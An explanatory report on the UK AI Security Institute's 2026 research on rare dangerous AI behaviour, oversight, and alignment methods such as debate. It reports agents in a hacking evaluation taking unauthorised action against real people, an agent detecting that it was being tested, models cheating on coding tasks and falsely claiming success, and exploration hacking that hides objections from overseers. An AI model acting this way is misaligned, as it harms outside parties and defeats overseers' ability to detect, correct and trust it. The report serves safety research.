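Propensity is harder to measure than capability. One success is enough to prove that a model can do something, but a model may still do something dangerous after any number of harmless runs. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs. The probability of not seeing this in 1,000 tests is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. AISI would need around 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the public gave the model a million tasks a day, the dangerous behaviour would occur about 100 times daily. AISI therefore wants methods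 that find rare behaviour faster than random sampling does.

Even 30,000 clean runs would be reassuring only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is not a safe assumption. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in its test environment had worked out the institute's name despite precautions against this.

### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026 AISI accidentally obtained evidence about models' propensity. The *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in which researchers ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models. They had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute paused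 its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The behaviour appeared in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, so it was common enough to detect without thousands of tests. However, the conditions were unusual, because the agents had a hacking task and fewer restrictions than a commercial product would have. People also noticed the activity and stopped it, so it was not a loss of control in the full sense. The runs did show that models can go well beyond their instructions in harmful ways unprompted, which the self-replication tests could not show.

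AISI's evidence on oversight also became more worrying. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* reported that progress had outpaced several risk-management practices, and that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Some measurements now support the March 2025 claim about a growing gap.

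In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026, AISI leaders De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that, without a change of course, AI might improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it. They said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This leaves open the possibility that the techniques will work.

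The letter's main new concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. AI companies already use their models to help make the next ones. If the models took over the whole process, each generation could take less time to develop than the last, but checking it would take people just as long. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". None of the agenda's eleven programmes was devoted to recursive self-improvement in 2025, although AISI had begun testing models on simplified AI research.

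Burnham read the words "highly uncertain" to a committee of MPs on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published the same day, omitted those words and quoted him as saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an agreement among the G20 countries that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

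### The sceptics' case

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of AISI's account of progress. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the idea that it could automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also expect that how soon AI affects the world will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

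AISI's own results give some support to the first of these arguments. Its steepest trends come from hacking and programming, where a computer can confirm success, and extra computing power helped much less where agents got little feedback. AI research includes both kinds of work. A model can test whether a change makes training faster, but deciding which question deserves a year's effort takes judgement. If models stay weak at work that needs such judgement, they could speed up research a great deal and still need people to direct it.

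The argument that slow adoption by organisations will delay AI's effects is less convincing for loss of control than for jobs or economic growth. A hospital may take years to adopt a new AI system, but an AI company can use one on its own code immediately. AISI considers AI developers' own systems one of the most critical places where a loss of control could begin, because models there may have access to sensitive code and equipment.

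In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that badly misinterprets its instructions will fail at that earlier stage. People already handle new drugs and new pilots this way. The approach works if early behaviour is a good guide to later behaviour. AISI disagrees that it is, because small trials miss rare behaviour and a model may detect that it is in a trial.

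Both sides can cite the July incident. In ten of 122 runs, agents at an organisation that specialises in AI risk acted harmfully without anyone telling them to. But ordinary security monitoring caught them, and ordinary measures such as tighter internet access were enough for most testing to resume. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would put more effort into defences of this general kind, and call society's resilience to AI the most neglected of them. Such defences are valuable whether or not superintelligence arrives, but they depend on people noticing that something has gone wrong, and AISI's December findings suggest that this is becoming harder.

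## The alignment research programme

Alignment means making AI systems that do not try to cause harm and that pursue what people intend. This part of the AI Security Institute's 2025 agenda starts from the premise that there are "no known reliable methods" to stop a sufficiently capable system from getting round its safeguards and causing harm. The institute's leaders were about as pessimistic in their letter of November 2026.

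AISI's control programme relies on people being able to audit what an untrustworthy AI has done, and AISI expects this to become too difficult once systems are capable enough. After that, safety depends on systems not attempting harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) examines how a developer could show that a particular system has no harmful goals. It takes no position on how likely AI systems are to develop such goals.

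### From safety case to research problem

The alignment team starts by drafting a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. AISI calls its drafts "sketches" because they mark where evidence is missing. An earlier sketch for the control programme was about whether a company could let an AI agent work on its internal systems without it leaking sensitive data. The answer depended on three claims: the testers had brought out the model's full ability to steal data, the protections would work as well in real use as in the tests, and the company had predicted the risk cautiously from the results.

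The team then looks for claims that nobody can yet support and turns each into a problem that a specialist could solve without mastering the whole field. For example, an alignment case may need a way to find inputs that would make a seemingly well-behaved model act maliciously, which AISI described as a separate problem called "eliciting bad contexts". Researchers who study the insides of neural networks can work on it while others design training methods on the assumption that someone will solve it. Finally, AISI funds people to do the work, including mathematicians and economists who have never worked on AI safety. In 2025 AISI thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

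*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment differ greatly from those in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI safety cases tend to justify a system after it is built. This criticism applies more to a company seeking to approve a model than to AISI, which uses safety case sketches to plan research. But if a sketch overlooks a hazard, AISI's method will not lead it to fund research on that hazard.

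### Honesty and asymptotic guarantees

The team chose honesty as its first target because a deceptive system could hide the information people need to judge its safety. Many routes to large-scale harm also involve deception. People could ask an honest system whether a proposed action was dangerous, or use it for further alignment research with less fear of sabotage. Honesty is also easier to define than good values, and people can sometimes check it.

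AISI wants to show that a system is honest using asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will have a stated property if its training has run to completion. Similarly, one can prove, without examining any particular player's brain, that a perfect noughts and crosses player never loses. Trusting a particular player also requires evidence that the player has learned to play perfectly.

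This approach is a compromise between experimenting on today's models, which may reveal little about much more capable ones, and producing a full formal proof that a huge neural network is safe, which may be too hard. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises AISI's alignment fund, argues that provable guarantees suit a problem where the solution must withstand "optimization pressure", meaning a system that searches hard for any weakness. However, existing guarantees of this kind cover some simpler learning algorithms but not neural networks.

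### The debate proposal

AISI's main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner. The judge is a person or a model trained to imitate one. Geoffrey Irving, later AISI's chief scientist, proposed the method with two colleagues in 2018. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means judging AI work that is too complex for people to check directly.

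*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a long piece of code and another looks for faults. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value, and the author defends it by tracing the function step by step. The critic disputes a step that uses a library of existing code, and the argument narrows to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

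The hope is that a capable opponent will always steer the debate to a point where a lie is easy to see. Honest answers would then be the winning strategy, and training the systems to win would make them honest. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer who relied on this would have to defend four claims:

1. The systems have learned to play the debate game about as well as possible, so neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
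2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low once the company puts the system to work, because training continues during use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The authors concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

According to Buhl and colleagues, debate made judges more accurate in experiments when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but this benefit had not carried over to cases where everyone had similar information. Most of the experiments used questions about a passage of text and simple debates that did little to break a problem down. A judge who has not read a story can learn a lot from two debaters who quote it. But a person judging a superhuman research agent may have all the same documents and lack only the skill to understand them, which is closer to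 the case where debate had not reliably helped.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

An honest debater can lose to an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two different large primes. The dishonest debater divides the whole numbers from 2 up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number has a factor, but no known method can find one in a reasonable time. If the honest debater must pick one range to challenge, the chance of picking the right one is 1 in 1,000, so the dishonest debater will nearly always defend a true claim and win.

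Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Such arguments had already arisen in debate experiments by 2020, without anyone designing them.

Prover-estimator debate gives the honest side an easier task. The prover, Alice, breaks her argument into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, her reward increases with the size of his error.

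In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor, and that each range has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that range. His estimates imply that Alice's conclusion is false. To show that he is badly wrong about any range, she would need to know where the factor is, which neither of them knows. Whichever range she picks, his estimate will probably be out by only 0.001, so she gains almost nothing.

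Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can earn at least a fixed average payoff against any estimator if she knows the answer to every claim and her argument meets a condition called stability. They also prove that, whatever strategy Alice uses, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can limit her average payoff. The limit is roughly that fixed amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. A developer could therefore use Alice's payoff to judge how often she was right.

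Stability means that small doubts about individual claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most *p* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × *p* of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice concludes that most studies do. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, her conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

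If 1,000 steps must all be correct, ρ is 1,000. Bob can then have only a 0.1% doubt about each step and still be certain that one of them is wrong, which is what he said about the prime number. He can't tell a correct argument of this kind from an obfuscated one, so the protocol rejects both.

Alice could present the argument in layers, halving it ten times to reach single steps. This keeps Bob's task manageable, because the proof's bound on his work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims he considers at once. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. But each halving has a ρ of 2, and the payoff guaranteed to an honest Alice over *d* layers is 1/ρ^(*d*+1). With ten layers this is 1/2,048, which would be a weak training signal.

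Rejecting a correct argument is safe, but the method would be of little use if many important arguments were unstable. Buhl and colleagues did not yet know how to show that important arguments are stable, and left that part of their sketch blank.

The main theorem in the first version of the proof contained an error because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the original three authors on a new version dated July 2026. This is mild evidence for AISI's method, since a precisely stated problem let other specialists find the error. It also shows that a safety case could rest on a faulty proof for about a year.

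### The failures that a guarantee allows

Learning theory usually guarantees that a system will be correct with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. This limits how many answers are wrong, but not which ones. If ε is 0.001, a million answers will still contain about 1,000 failures. If these are random, most may do little damage. But a capable system with harmful goals might concentrate its failures on the answers that matter most, such as whether its successor is safe to release.

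Buhl and colleagues therefore confine their argument to settings where a disaster would require many bad actions. They imagine an AI research agent in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for 12 hours on a question that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, ε is 0.001, and slipping a false result past the company's checks takes 50 bad actions. The agent will take only about ten bad actions per run, so it will probably fail even if it chooses them carefully. The resets are meant to stop it from continuing a plan across runs, because it would then need only about five runs to succeed.

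The authors accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet these conditions. They hope that earlier, carefully confined systems could do some of the research needed to make later ones safe.

### Reluctant debaters and mistaken judges

The theorems describe how the best debaters behave, but training may not produce them. A model could hide a certain kind of objection from people by never raising it in a debate. Training can only reward what a model tries, so the model would never learn to use the objection. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and train its opponent harder. If the frozen debater's score does not fall, it was probably not neglecting better strategies. Buhl and colleagues had no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, and called this "a major gap".

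Human judges are another weakness. Their random mistakes should average out over many debates. But if people reliably fall for a certain kind of false claim, training will teach the debaters to make it.

When AISI's alignment team presented its plan on the Alignment Forum, one reader wrote that they did not expect debate to work but welcomed the plan because it led to smaller problems whose solutions would be useful anyway. They thought "systematic human error" was too broad a notion to define first and deal with afterwards, since any error looks systematic if you study it in enough detail. They wanted research on how to build up such concepts safely or get them from other learning processes.

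The team agreed that some of its results should be useful even if debate is not used. It proposed to assume that people are wrong about a small but unknown fraction of questions. The debate would check whether errors in a fraction of that size could reverse the answer and, if so, give "uncertain" as its result. The team admitted that this was still a big assumption about people.

The reply avoids the problem of definition, because nobody has to say which errors are systematic. However, someone still has to estimate how often people are wrong. If people are wrong about a fifth of difficult research questions, the system might report uncertainty about nearly everything.

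### Trusting AI to do the research

Many AI developers hope that AI will do much of the alignment research, with each generation of systems helping to show that the next is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could fail disastrously even if the systems doing the research are not scheming, because they could still make mistakes that people may not notice.

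Researchers cannot safely test a dangerous system by releasing it, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it shows. They must also combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%, but if they share a blind spot, it could be as high as 10%. Copies of one AI model are likely to share blind spots because they had the same training.

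Training an AI researcher on human approval also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but this may get harder as the work becomes more complex. Later experiments expose earlier mistakes in most sciences, but a mistake in alignment might come to light only after a company had released a dangerous system.

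The paper adds that debate may not solve this, because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share flaws. The criticism is credible because three of its four authors also wrote the debate sketch.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for ten known failures, with 28 human researchers as a comparison. But benchmarks or automated tools could measure success on these tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about work that has no such measure. The study's authors warn that their results may not extend to that work, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

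### The Alignment Project

AISI pays outside specialists to work on these problems through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. This was a large sum for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder of such work, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

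The fund reached £27 million on 20 February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants, which average about £450,000.

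The projects cover much more than debate. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour, and what the system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. These are the projects' aims, and the grants had run for less than ten months by early December 2026.

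AISI had expected to open a second round of applications in summer 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely that year, though the institute still planned other academic grants.

AISI also lost some of the people behind the programme. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons but would stay on as an adviser. He founded a non-profit, Resolution, with colleagues from AISI's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports several times the Alignment Project's funding, although $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs.

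Resolution's founders still want asymptotic guarantees. They plan to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They wrote that debate would be "useless" if practical training could not reach the safe strategies the theory describes. They know of no single approach that is very likely to work, so they will pursue several at once and use AI to speed up the research. They chose to stay outside the AI companies, partly so they could speak out more freely if they found only obstacles.
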